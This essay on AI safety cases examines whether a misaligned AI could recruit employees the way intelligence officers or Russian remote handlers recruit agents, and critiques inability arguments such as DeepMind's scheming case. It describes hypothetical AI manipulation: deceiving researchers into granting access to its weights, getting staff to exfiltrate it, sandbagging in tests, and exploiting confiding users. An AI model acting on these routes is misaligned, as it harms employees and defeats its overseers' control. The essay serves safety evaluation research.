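# Where the comparison between human recruiters and AI manipulators fails, and what that does to claims that an AI could not recruit people

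## How human recruiters work, and what it means to say an AI cannot do it

In intelligence work, recruitment means an officer getting someone to steal secrets or carry out tasks for a foreign service, usually in breach of that person's duties to an employer or a country. Fraudsters and child groomers win people over in a broadly similar way. *Recruiter* can therefore cover anyone, human or AI, who tries to get a person to act for them against that person's duties or interests. The *target* is the person they approach.

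Recruitment matters to AI developers because a model with harmful aims might get further by winning over a person with access than by attacking a computer system directly. A developer can argue that a model poses no such danger by pointing to a stage of recruitment at which the model fails. The strength of this argument depends on what the stages are and whether an AI would have to pass through them.

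### The recruitment cycle

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the six stages that the agency's officers follow: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and either handing over the agent or ending the relationship. The recruiter is called the "case officer" and the person recruited is called the "agent".

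In spotting, the officer has to find people who could supply the information that analysts or policymakers want. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, taught its recruiters that one bad agent could endanger a whole organisation. In assessing, the officer narrows the field by establishing whether each candidate really has the position and access to be useful, and begins to form a view of the candidate's motives, vulnerabilities and suitability.

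Developing a target means building a relationship, which lets the officer keep assessing them and see how they respond to a first small request. Burkett describes the officer's role shifting from associate to friend, and later to sounding board and confidant. The next stage is recruitment itself, when the target must agree to spy, and to do so they must believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, which include prison and death. There is also a free-rider problem, because even someone who wants the officer's side to win can let others take the risks.

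Handling covers everything after the agent agrees. The agent has to keep doing well in the job that provides access, while meeting the officer's requests and travelling to and from meetings undetected. The officer trains, tasks and debriefs the agent, and sometimes has to suspend the relationship because the agent is burning out. Finally, the officer either ends contact or hands the agent to a successor, who has to take over the first officer's authority.

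The scheme is still in use. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer now at the RAND Corporation, describes officers' daily work in the same terms. Mulligan writes that an officer has to persuade the target first to meet, then to become an agent, and then to keep providing secrets. A recruiter who could only deliver one excellent pitch would not get far with this kind of agent.

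But not every agent passes through the stages in order. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, meaning to sell some information once, for $50,000. No Soviet officer had courted him. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, paid him, assured him that his safety came before everything else, and turned the single sale into nine years of spying. According to Mulligan, many of the most valuable agents of the United States and other countries began as "walk-ins" like Ames.

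### Why people agree

Burkett's article compares two accounts of motive. The older one is known by the mnemonic MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. On money, Burkett cites a US Defense Department study of Americans who spied, in which 47 per cent of those active in the 32 years after 1947 said they did it for money. Among those exposed in the 1980s, the figure was 74 per cent. Ideology covers people such as Ana Montes, a senior American defence analyst who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a salary. Compromise means blackmail or a similar threat. CIA training discourages it because coerced agents tend to be resentful and do the minimum. Ego includes flattered vanity, wounded pride and the wish for revenge, as with a military officer passed over for promotion.

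Burkett complains that MICE directs attention to weaknesses and that officers who rely on it misread their agents. An officer who thinks an agent works only for money may cut off payment to enforce discipline, and so turn a committed collaborator into someone who does work only for money and whose reports nobody can trust.

The alternative, RASCLS, is named for six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in the 1980s. People feel bound to return favours (reciprocation), defer to those who seem to have rank or expertise (authority), and want what may soon be unavailable (scarcity). They try to act consistently with what they have already said and done (commitment and consistency), respond to people who resemble and praise them (liking), and copy others when they are unsure how to behave (social proof). Commitment best explains how a target moves through the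 cycle. Someone who has agreed to a harmless proposition and then handed over something trivial finds the next request harder to refuse.

Burkett reinterprets several famous cases this way. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans in the 1950s for money to support both a wife and a mistress. Burkett thinks Popov was also influenced by his case officer, who reminded him of his older brother, helped him look competent at work, and reinforced his anger at the Soviet treatment of peasants.

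The evidence for RASCLS is uneven. Cialdini drew on experiments, but they tested requests far smaller than treason. Burkett's examples are old cases with known outcomes, and a flexible scheme can nearly always be made to fit such cases. The contrast between the two accounts is still useful for thinking about AI. Money and compromise require the recruiter to have something to offer or threaten with, whereas most of the RASCLS principles can work through conversation, although authority and social proof depend partly on the organisation behind the officer.

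In 2020 Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor proposed a comparable sequence for in-person child sexual grooming, with five stages: victim selection, gaining access and isolating the child, trust development, desensitisation to sexual content and physical contact, and maintenance after the abuse. They asked 18 experts to rate the stages and a list of 77 behaviours. The ratings supported the five stages and 42 of the behaviours, so the model is based on expert agreement rather than direct observation of offenders.

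In both grooming and espionage, the recruiter selects someone, builds trust before asking for anything serious, makes small requests before large ones, and depends on secrecy. Groomers commonly persuade the victim that the relationship is exclusive and needs protection from outsiders, as *Why They Speak Up (or Don't)*, a 2025 study of young victims, describes, while a spy has to lead a double life for years. The parallel has limits. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, a 2026 review, stresses the imbalance of power between adult and child and the child's limited ability to recognise manipulation, neither of which applies in the same way to a government official. It still seems significant that such different offences share an order of events. However, both models describe what human recruiters have done, which doesn't establish that nothing else would work.

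### Safety cases and the three arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and industries from aviation to autonomous vehicles have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. In the paper's sketch, the system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments are the reasons for believing the system meets the objective, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof because the system is assumed to be unsafe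 at the start. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments available to AI developers into four types. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) applied three of them to manipulation. They left out deference, which relies on the judgement of trusted AI advisers. They had in mind a model with its own aims, working inside the company that built it, which might try to talk employees into widening its access or copying it to an outside server.

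An inability argument is that the model could not recruit people even if it tried and nothing stopped it. A control argument is that even if the model were capable, it would be stopped by safeguards, such as monitors that read its conversations or training that helps staff to recognise manipulation. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not try, even if it could succeed. Different findings would refute each argument. If a model wins people over in a test without safeguards, that is evidence against the inability argument, but it does not refute the control argument unless the model can also do it with the safeguards in place.

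Dassanayake and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence that a model cannot do a task. Direct evidence comes from giving the model the whole task, with human participants and in conditions close to deployment, and finding that it almost never succeeds (they give 0.1 per cent as an example of a maximum success rate). Testers must make sure the model is performing at its full ability, since developers train models to refuse such work and a model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose. Indirect evidence shows that the model lacks an ability the task is thought to require. The abilities they propose are situational awareness (the model's understanding of what it is and where it is running), strategic planning, and theory of mind (the capacity to work out what other people believe, want and feel).

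They call indirect evidence weaker because it assumes that the list of abilities covers every way the model might mount an attack. Another difficulty is that a model's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. A model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short exchange. They advise relying on direct evidence where possible and adding indirect evidence where necessary. This may be difficult, since they also doubt that testers can try blackmail, bribery or coercion on human participants.

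### From the cycle to an inability claim

The recruitment cycle offers a ready-made list of abilities for an indirect argument. This use of it can be called the recruitment decomposition, and the argument goes as follows:

1. To recruit someone, a recruiter must be able to spot, assess, develop, recruit and handle them.
2. The model fails at one of these, say developing, even when testers do everything they can to bring the ability out.
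3. The model will go on failing at it for as long as the deployment lasts.
4. Therefore the model cannot recruit anyone.

(Handing over drops out, because a recruiter can do harm without ever passing an agent on.) The reasoning is valid, so the doubt falls on the premises, and above all on the word "must". Suppose that people can also be recruited by some route that skips developing. The model's overall chance of success is then

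P(success) = P(success through the cycle) + P(success by another route).

If a model fails a test of developing, the share assigned to the cycle falls to zero, but the share assigned to other routes does not change. Adding stages to the list does not help. Each new stage gives the model another test to fail, but it also adds another claim, possibly false, that the stage is indispensable. For example, Cherkashin did not need to spot or court Ames, so a test of Cherkashin's skill at either would have been a poor guide to the damage he could do.

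Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, address this problem openly in their template for cyberattacks. Whenever they break a claim into parts, they add a side-claim that the breakdown is complete, which the developer must defend. They then separate conventional attacks, which developers can list and test from past experience, from novel attacks that resemble nothing known. For novel attacks they rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety case. They also recommend testing the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. The recruitment cycle, in which a recruiter patiently cultivates a well-placed official, is close to the hardest route, and a model that cannot manage it might still get someone to do one small harmful thing.

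Google DeepMind made a similar argument about a different danger in 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that such harm would require both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that the model lacked this combination. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

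The premise about stealth fared worse under review. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers called this "an intuitive analogy" but gave counterexamples. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of erroneous orders and losses of more than $460 million. In 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Both were accidents, so they do not prove that a scheming model would find a similar opening, but they undermine the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. The reviewers added that AI systems are a poor match for human employees because they work faster and at greater scale, tend to fail in the same way at the same time, and can produce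 more than people can check.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which revises the DeepMind argument, notes the more general objection that an AI may use strategies with no human counterpart, in which case a comparison with human ability may understate the risk. The paper neither resolves this objection nor proposes another threshold. Its revised case relies mainly on control, and it argues that there are strong reasons to remove the inability branch.

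The objection is somewhat weaker for recruitment, because the target is still human. MICE and RASCLS describe the target, and there is no obvious reason why people would stop wanting money or returning favours when the recruiter is an AI. But the stages of recruitment describe how human officers work, given what they can and cannot do. A recruiter with different strengths and weaknesses might skip some stages or get stuck where a human would not.

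### How the two kinds of recruiter differ

SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) goes through the cycle with AI in mind and touches on most of the relevant differences. SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American policy organisation, and it based the report on workshops, consultations and open sources rather than on tests. On the central point the report pulls in two directions. It credits AI with building rapport and trust through long conversations, and it also maintains that no algorithm can build the trust needed to make someone betray their country. The differences that bear on an inability claim are these:

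- A human recruiter can meet the target in person, whereas an AI reaches people through screens and speakers.
- An intelligence service gives its officers money and colleagues, whereas an AI has only what its setting supplies.
- A human recruiter has an identity, real or assumed, that a target can try to check, whereas an AI has no personal history of its own.
- An officer remembers the target from one meeting to the next, whereas an AI depends on whatever its setting stores between conversations.
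- Waiting uses up an officer's working time, whereas an AI can wait at almost no cost.
- An officer can court only a limited number of targets, whereas many instances (running copies) of one model can approach thousands of people at once.
- An officer can talk to a target where nobody is recording, whereas an AI's words pass through computer systems that can keep them.

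## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Whether any of these differences helps a developer depends on what the developer says the model cannot do. "The model cannot recruit people" is too vague to test, because reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it would be refuted by a stranger answering a message, a user giving away a password, or an official passing on secrets for years.

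### What to put in the claim

The main claim of DeepMind's safety case on scheming was that the model, in a given deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticizes the terms of this claim as unclear. "AI model" might mean the bare model or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and scaffold (the software that runs it). DeepMind had not stated how many copies would run or what would happen after an update. "Internal deployment" might mean deployment within DeepMind alone or across the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had also set no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply one: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

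*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives a better-specified claim. Its example is RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for its robots. The claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, where unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The agent is a particular combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. If the company changes any of these, it must check the agent again before letting it add code to the company's products.

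For recruitment, a developer needs to specify five things.

To be testable, a claim that an AI could not recruit people must specify the model's version, tools, memory and permissions. A model that keeps notes on everyone it talks to is a different system from one that keeps none.

**The setting.** This covers what the model is there to do, which channels it can use, and what money and accounts it has.

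**The people within reach.** A coding agent might talk to a dozen programmers, and an office assistant to the whole staff. If the assistant can send email, it can also reach outsiders. Their access matters as much as their number, since one system administrator may be able to do more damage than a hundred sales staff.

The harmful act is best defined by what the person does, regardless of what they believe. An employee who copies confidential files to an outside server has done the same damage whether they meant to betray the company or thought they were making a backup.

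A target won over in March may not act until June, so the developer should state what period the claim covers and whether later acts count. The RobotCorp paper handles a similar delay by counting harm over the whole life of any product that the agent helped to write.

The rewritten claim might look like this (the details are invented):

> Suppose that nobody is monitoring version 4 of the model and that, between 1 January and 31 March, it uses the tools, memory and permissions in the deployment record to try to get an employee to copy it to an outside server. The probability that any of the company's 400 employees copies it there, in that period or the following year, is below 1 in 1,000.

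The condition "even if misaligned" makes this a claim about what an AI is unable to do. DeepMind's reviewers called that condition untestable, but testers can instruct or train a model to try to recruit people.

The number replaces "cannot" because no experiment could show that an AI cannot recruit people. Authors choose very different numbers. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model copies itself out of the company. The RobotCorp paper acknowledges that its 1 in 10,000 was not derived from anything. A reviewer should ask any developer where its figure came from.

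### Multiplying the stages

The claim concerns the whole deployment, but the calculation begins with one person. The per-target success rate, written *p*, is the probability that one approach to one person ends in the harmful act. If success requires passing every stage, *p* is the product of the stage probabilities:

p = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅

Each *s* is the probability of passing a stage given that the recruiter has passed all the earlier ones. The following figures are invented, and later calculations will use them again:

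| Stage | Probability of passing | Left from 1,000 people approached |
|---|---|---|
| The target replies | 20% | 200 |
| The recruiter assesses the target correctly | 50% | 100 |
| A relationship forms | 20% | 20 |
| The target agrees | 10% | 2 |
| The target follows through | 50% | 1 |

So *p* is 0.1 per cent, although no single stage looks especially hard.

The condition about earlier stages matters because people who answer messages from strangers and then form a relationship with them are probably easier to persuade than the average employee. Suppose testers measure 10 per cent agreement among ordinary staff, but the true figure for the 20 people remaining is 30 per cent. The real *p* is then 0.3 per cent, three times what the testers report.

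Testers can measure the early stages on real employees. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes a 2020 experiment in which psychologists at MITRE, an American research organisation, sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. The three messages came from a supposed recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. They were adapted from messages that real adversaries had used, and each was more openly suspicious than the last. The psychologists wanted to know why people fail to report such approaches, but the same design would also measure how often people reply. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for the last two stages, at least not with real secrets. A calculated *p* will therefore usually combine measurements with guesses, and an error in a guess will cause an error in *p*.

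The inability argument is attractive because the factors are multiplied. If the model can never form a relationship, the third factor is zero and so is *p*, however good the model is at everything else. In practice, a test is more likely to show that the model does badly than that it always fails. If relationships form in 2 per cent of cases instead of 20, *p* is 0.01 per cent, which may or may not be low enough. DeepMind's reviewers had a related worry that the scheming case treated ability as something a model either has or lacks.

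### Usual stages and necessary stages

The product is correct only if every stage is necessary, meaning that no route to the harmful act avoids it. Burkett's account of the recruitment cycle is good evidence that human recruiters normally go through these stages, but an argument that an AI could not recruit people requires the stages to be necessary.

A deceived employee may do what a recruiter wants without ever agreeing to anything improper, so recruitment may not require even agreement, the element that seems hardest to leave out. Deception is one of three kinds of manipulation that Dassanayake and colleagues distinguish, along with changing a person's incentives and persuading them. In one of their scenarios, a model working on safety research builds up a record of useful contributions and then asks for access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), supposedly to look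 for vulnerabilities. The researchers who grant the request think they are making the company safer. They have given the model what it asked for without ever choosing to betray anyone.

If agreement isn't a necessary stage, it is hard to be confident that the others are. Perhaps the only stages necessary by definition are that the model's words reach somebody and that somebody acts.

A developer can still argue that a stage is necessary in a particular setting, but has to look for exceptions first. Clymer and colleagues set out the standard form of inability argument, in which a "red team" of testers lists the strategies that an AI or its users might try, then designs tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do. The argument works only if the red team is roughly as good at finding strategies as the AI and its users. Clymer and colleagues concede that this could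 be difficult to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything.

### Five effects of a difference

A difference between human and AI recruiters can affect the calculation in five ways. The table applies each separately to the invented example.

| Effect | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It removes a stage | The target writes first, so a reply is certain | *p* rises from 0.1% to 0.5% |
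| It opens another route | The model tricks a further 5 people in 10,000 without any relationship | *p* rises to 0.15%, and 0.05% remains even if relationships never form |
| It changes a stage's probability | Relationships form in 4% of cases instead of 20% | *p* falls to 0.02% |
| It changes the number of attempts | The model approaches 1,000 people instead of 10 | *p* stays the same, but the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 1 |
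| It changes the cost of failure | A rejected approach no longer ends the campaign | *p* stays the same, but the model can keep trying |

The last two effects are easy to miss in a test of single conversations because they don't change *p*. They matter because the rewritten claim limits the chance that at least one person commits the harmful act. A *p* of 1 in 1,000 would not satisfy a limit of 1 in 1,000 if the model could approach all 400 employees.

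A single difference between human and AI recruiters can also have opposing effects. Lacking a body might make it harder for an AI to form relationships, but it might also make a failed approach less risky, because there is no recruiter to arrest. A developer who counts only the first effect will overstate the case that an AI could not recruit people.

### Targets who come to the recruiter

Spotting and approaching a target are the stages that an AI can most obviously do without, because in many cases human recruiters do without them too. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used open published sources to compile figures on 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. They fall into three groups according to when they began:

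| Began | Volunteered | Recruited | Share who volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 33 | 51% |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 27 | 64% |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 27 | 59% |

Of the 27 people recruited in the most recent group, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and friends or relatives, rather than professionals, recruited the other 11. Foreign services therefore did the recruiting in only about a quarter of all the recent cases, which include people whom nobody recruited.

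These figures cover only publicly known cases, so they omit spies who were never caught. The most recent group also includes people who leaked secrets to the press, few of whom would have needed a recruiter. Volunteering is not an easy way to succeed. During the 1980s, when volunteers were most common, the authorities intercepted 39 per cent of offenders before they had passed on anything. Herbig attributes that decade's failures to young enlisted servicemen trying to make money. Many volunteers begin by contacting an embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies they are likely to approach.

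Recruitment from outside is rarer still among malicious insiders in general. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders recruited or induced 157 of them, or 14 per cent of those on record. However, the number of cases doesn't measure how much harm they did. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach people who worry about AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that the insiders able to do the most harm are those whom a capable outside power recruits and directs.

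It isn't obvious who would volunteer to help an AI. Ames went to the Soviet embassy because the Soviet Union could pay him, and an AI may have no money to offer. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest one possible group: employees who come to believe that the model is owed moral consideration and that the company's restrictions wrong it. Even a few such people would matter to the calculation, because a volunteer has already made contact and agreed. In the invented example, that leaves only assessment and follow-through, so *p* for a volunteer is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. If one employee in 1,000 is like this, they add 0.025 percentage points to the average *p*, even if the model fails every test of relationship-building.

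People who already confide in an assistant are a more common case. They have not decided to help it do anything wrong, but they start the conversation themselves, often about work or private troubles. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that a model could learn compromising facts about an employee this way. If the reply and the relationship are both certain, *p* in the invented example rises from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent.

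That figure assumes that confiding users agree as readily as the people the recruiter had cultivated, which may well be wrong. Someone can trust an assistant with a draft resignation letter and still be appalled when it asks for a password. If agreement falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, *p* is 0.25 per cent, still higher than the original figure. Tests to find the real number should use existing users, because an experiment in which the model has to write to strangers would include two obstacles that an office assistant doesn't face.

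### Skills, resources and safeguards

A model may fail to recruit someone for reasons that have little to do with its skill. If a target would hand over a document for $5,000 but the model has no money, the failed attempt doesn't show that the model is bad at finding the right person or making the offer. The result could change as soon as somebody connected the model to a payment service.

An AI's attempt to recruit someone can fail because the model lacks a skill, because it lacks a resource, or because a safeguard stops or exposes the attempt. Skills are the model's own abilities, such as working out what a worried person wants to hear. Resources come from the setting and include money, accounts, internet access and storage for notes. Logs of the model's conversations are part of a safeguard if somebody reads them and can act on what they find. They belong in a control argument, but they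 have no bearing on whether the model could persuade an employee.

Clymer and colleagues count an AI as unable to cause an unacceptable outcome only if it could not do so in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Showing that the AI lacks a resource does not meet this standard, because it would have that resource in some realistic settings.

DeepMind presented its case as an inability argument, but the external reviewers noticed that it relied on human oversight, which made it look more like a control argument. This reliance became a practical problem when the RobotCorp paper tried to reuse the case. DeepMind could assume that its own staff and systems were watching the model, but a customer who buys the model does not get that oversight.

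Mixing the categories can also lead a developer to count the same safeguard twice. Suppose testers leave the monitors on and measure a *p* of 0.1 per cent. The developer then reports that the monitors catch nine attempts in ten and reduces the figure to 0.01 per cent. But the 0.1 per cent already includes the monitors' effect. To find out what the model itself can do, testers should repeat a failed attempt with the missing resource supplied and the safeguards off. If the model then succeeds, the claim of inability applied only to the original setting.

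A developer could fairly reply that a safety case concerns a model deployed in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues include a step for justifying assumptions about the setting. If the company can guarantee that the model has no way to pay anyone, it would be strange to ignore this when estimating the risk from bribery.

The reply is right, but to call the arrangement guaranteed, the developer should be able to say who could change it, how anyone would notice, and what would then happen to the claim. The guarantee must also rule out the model obtaining the resource for itself, for instance by asking a user to pay. The RobotCorp paper recommends a practice from the railway industry, in which the supplier of a component lists the conditions under which its safety claim holds and the duties that fall on the buyer. For an AI recruiter, such a list might include "no payment accounts" and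 "no memory between users". The claim would then be that this deployment cannot recruit people as long as all the listed conditions hold.

A claim about the model alone would be more useful to customers, since it would hold wherever they installed it. RobotCorp expresses doubt that developers will be able to make such claims about the most capable systems for much longer. It cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence of how much stealth and situational awareness these systems now have.

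### What the RobotCorp team left out

The RobotCorp exercise also shows how a careful team can miss recruitment altogether. Over 12 weeks, four people with backgrounds in fields such as safety engineering and autonomous vehicles played the expert who writes the safety case and the manager who has to rely on it. They began with DeepMind's case, found it unsuitable, and built their own around controls. They analysed how the coding agent could cause harm and held a session to think of objections. The resulting case covered sabotaged product code and direct attacks by the agent on the company's own systems, but not recruitment.

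After that, the team compared their work for the first time with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, and found several gaps. They had not considered that the AI might exert a malign influence over employees, make an already ill-disposed employee more capable, or help an outsider get into the company's systems. They wrote that these findings deserved further investigation but that they had no time for it.

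This was a role-play about an invented company, so it provides no evidence that a coding agent would try to influence anyone or that it would succeed. It does show that people listing the ways an AI could do harm may think of code and networks but forget that it could influence their colleagues.

It also suggests a better use for the comparison with humans. DeepMind had used the comparison to set a minimum level of stealth. The RobotCorp team used it to look for routes they had missed, which it can help with even if it is inexact. Martin and Mercer similarly think the right kind of comparison can help to generate hypotheses, though they warn that humans and AI systems differ so much that comparisons can be dangerous. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

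Adding the missing route to the RobotCorp case would not be straightforward. The authors divide their 1 in 10,000 equally between harms that involve human malice and harms that don't, and put scheming by the AI in the second group. Sabotage by an employee whom the AI has persuaded belongs in both. The authors assign such cases by their dominant cause, but they have not tried this rule on mixed cases, and they leave human malice to a separate safety case that they did not write. The teams responsible for the two safety cases could therefore each assume that the other was covering recruitment. Defining the harmful act by what the employee does, whatever the motive, would at least make it clear that somebody has to count it.

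## Does a recruiter need to meet people in person?

Human recruiters do not always need to meet their recruits. Since 2022, Russia's intelligence services have induced people across Europe to burn warehouses, deface monuments and photograph infrastructure, often through a messaging app and without sending an officer near them. A developer might list an AI's inability to meet people in person first among the reasons why it could not recruit anyone, but this reason is weaker than it would be if recruiters always had to meet their recruits.

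### Russia's low-level agents

Russia turned to this method partly because European governments expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers who had been working under diplomatic cover, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit Disposable Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), which cites officials who spoke to the *Financial Times*, Russia's intelligence services then looked to criminals, migrants and the unemployed to carry out surveillance, arson or vandalism for small payments. Some of the recruiters used to sign up fighters in poor Russian regions for the mercenary group Wagner. A low-level agent is someone who takes on a single simple task in this way, often online and for pay.

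*Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes one such operation in London in March 2024. Three people in their twenties drove to an industrial estate, set fire to a warehouse and filmed the blaze. One of the units they burned held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The video went to Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old in contact with Wagner through the messaging app Telegram, who had recruited others to do the job. British investigators found that the three arsonists did not know they were working for Russia.

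The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, has been counting these cases with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 per cent of the perpetrators had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Forty-four had criminal records, and eleven were under 18. Around half travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards. Money was the most important motive, and most of the 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views were also willing to take payment.

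*Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) analyses a similar dataset of 145 agents who had taken part in sabotage, arson and other disruptive activities. Most were men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were overrepresented. Schuurman used social network analysis, which maps who is connected to whom, and found strict hierarchies divided into separate compartments. Intelligence officers work through handlers and intermediaries so that Russia can deny involvement, although careless security sometimes exposes a direct link. The two datasets cover the same campaign and presumably many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

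More than a third of the agents in Schuurman's data took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in more than one country. These figures contradict the common description of such agents as "disposable" and a Euronews (2025) report that their handlers rarely use them again. An earlier version of the study, with 127 agents, was titled *Russia's disposable agents* (2025), but the published article calls them "low-level agents". *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, objects to the word because it draws attention away from unidentified recruits who are moving on to harder tasks.

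It is hard to know how far to trust the reuse figure, because a dataset can contain only agents whom somebody has identified. An agent who carries out four attacks has four chances of being noticed, which would make reuse look more common than it is. But police who arrest someone after a first attack prevent a second, which would lower the figure. Even so, a remote recruiter evidently can get the same person to do more than one job.

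### A recruitment conversation

OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) shows what the first contact can look like. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, and several European news organisations invented Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Estonian who needed money. On 10 July 2024 they wrote as him to "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot"), a Telegram account that a Wagner-linked channel with 550,000 subscribers had repeatedly advertised. A person seemed to be answering, despite the account's name.

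The recruiter asked for Ivanov's name, birthday, location and proof of identity, then about his military experience and whether he had ever killed anyone. He offered at least $10,000 per mission and suggested burning military vehicles or committing murder. To start, he wanted a video of Ivanov practising with a firebomb. The journalists asked about prices and other jobs instead, and ended the conversation after the recruiter told Ivanov to suggest his own targets. They showed the transcript to officials from five security agencies. Four said it closely resembled real cases, although nobody has linked this account to a particular attack.

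Very little of the recruitment cycle took place in this exchange. An advertisement replaced spotting, and a short questionnaire replaced assessment. The recruiter did not try to develop a relationship. He was brisk and at times rude, and he took Ivanov's politics for granted. The journalists had given Ivanov a family, a hometown and hobbies in case the recruiter questioned him closely, but most of the questions were about what Ivanov could do.

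The practice video would have tested whether Ivanov followed instructions and made the next request harder to refuse, both of which an officer does over months of friendship. ICCT found the same pattern among real agents, who often began with very simple tasks for very little money. The tasks and the pay then grew, in some cases ending in major arson or explosives attacks. Burkett's principle of commitment and consistency seems to work here without any liking between the two people.

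Some remote recruiters may not need the target to agree to a crime. In 2023 Russia accused Ukrainian operatives of tricking elderly Russians into setting fire to military recruitment offices. According to CEPA's *Terrorism's Future*, the operatives allegedly posed as police or creditors and offered to recover the victims' stolen savings. If this wartime allegation is accurate, the operatives got people who had no wish to help Ukraine to commit serious crimes.

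None of these cases shows that recruitment can work without any physical contact. The German broadcaster DW, summarising ICCT's first report, describes recruitment as mainly online but also through friends and family. ICCT's update adds recruitment in prisons, where handlers organised several operations, and through old acquaintances in occupied Ukraine who had begun working for Russian military intelligence. A group of 11 Serbians reportedly received training in Serbia before carrying out provocations in France and Germany. Roughly 90 per cent of all perpetrators acted with at least one other person. ICCT gives no figure for the share of agents recruited entirely online.

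So someone in these networks is usually physically present, even if the person giving the orders isn't. An AI could copy the arrangement by recruiting one person remotely and leaving the rest to them, as Wagner apparently did with Earl. The AI would then depend on how persuasive and careful that person was.

### Failures, arrests and costs

The number of attacks is weak evidence of how often an approach succeeds, because nobody knows how many people saw an advertisement and ignored it, or took the first payment and disappeared. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security think tank, described the method to OCCRP as "trash fishing", meaning that very few approaches succeed, but added that they cost very little. The per-target success rate, *p*, is therefore probably tiny, though no one can calculate it from the published cases.

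More is known about the plots that got further. ICCT and GLOBSEC's first report covered 110 incidents. According to an online summary, *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, the perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, or 19 per cent. An attack can also fail without police intervention. In September 2024 two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn equipment intended for Ukraine but could not ignite it.

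Arrests are common, at least in the cases that become public. Estonia's security service arrested more than a dozen people in one investigation into vandalism of monuments and cars, and by September 2024 courts had convicted nine. That month Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said the criminals Russia hires were unreliable, unprofessional and usually caught by the authorities. But published cases are often ones that investigators have solved. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and, according to ICCT, they rarely identify those responsible. The share of agents who get caught could be much lower than the known cases suggest.

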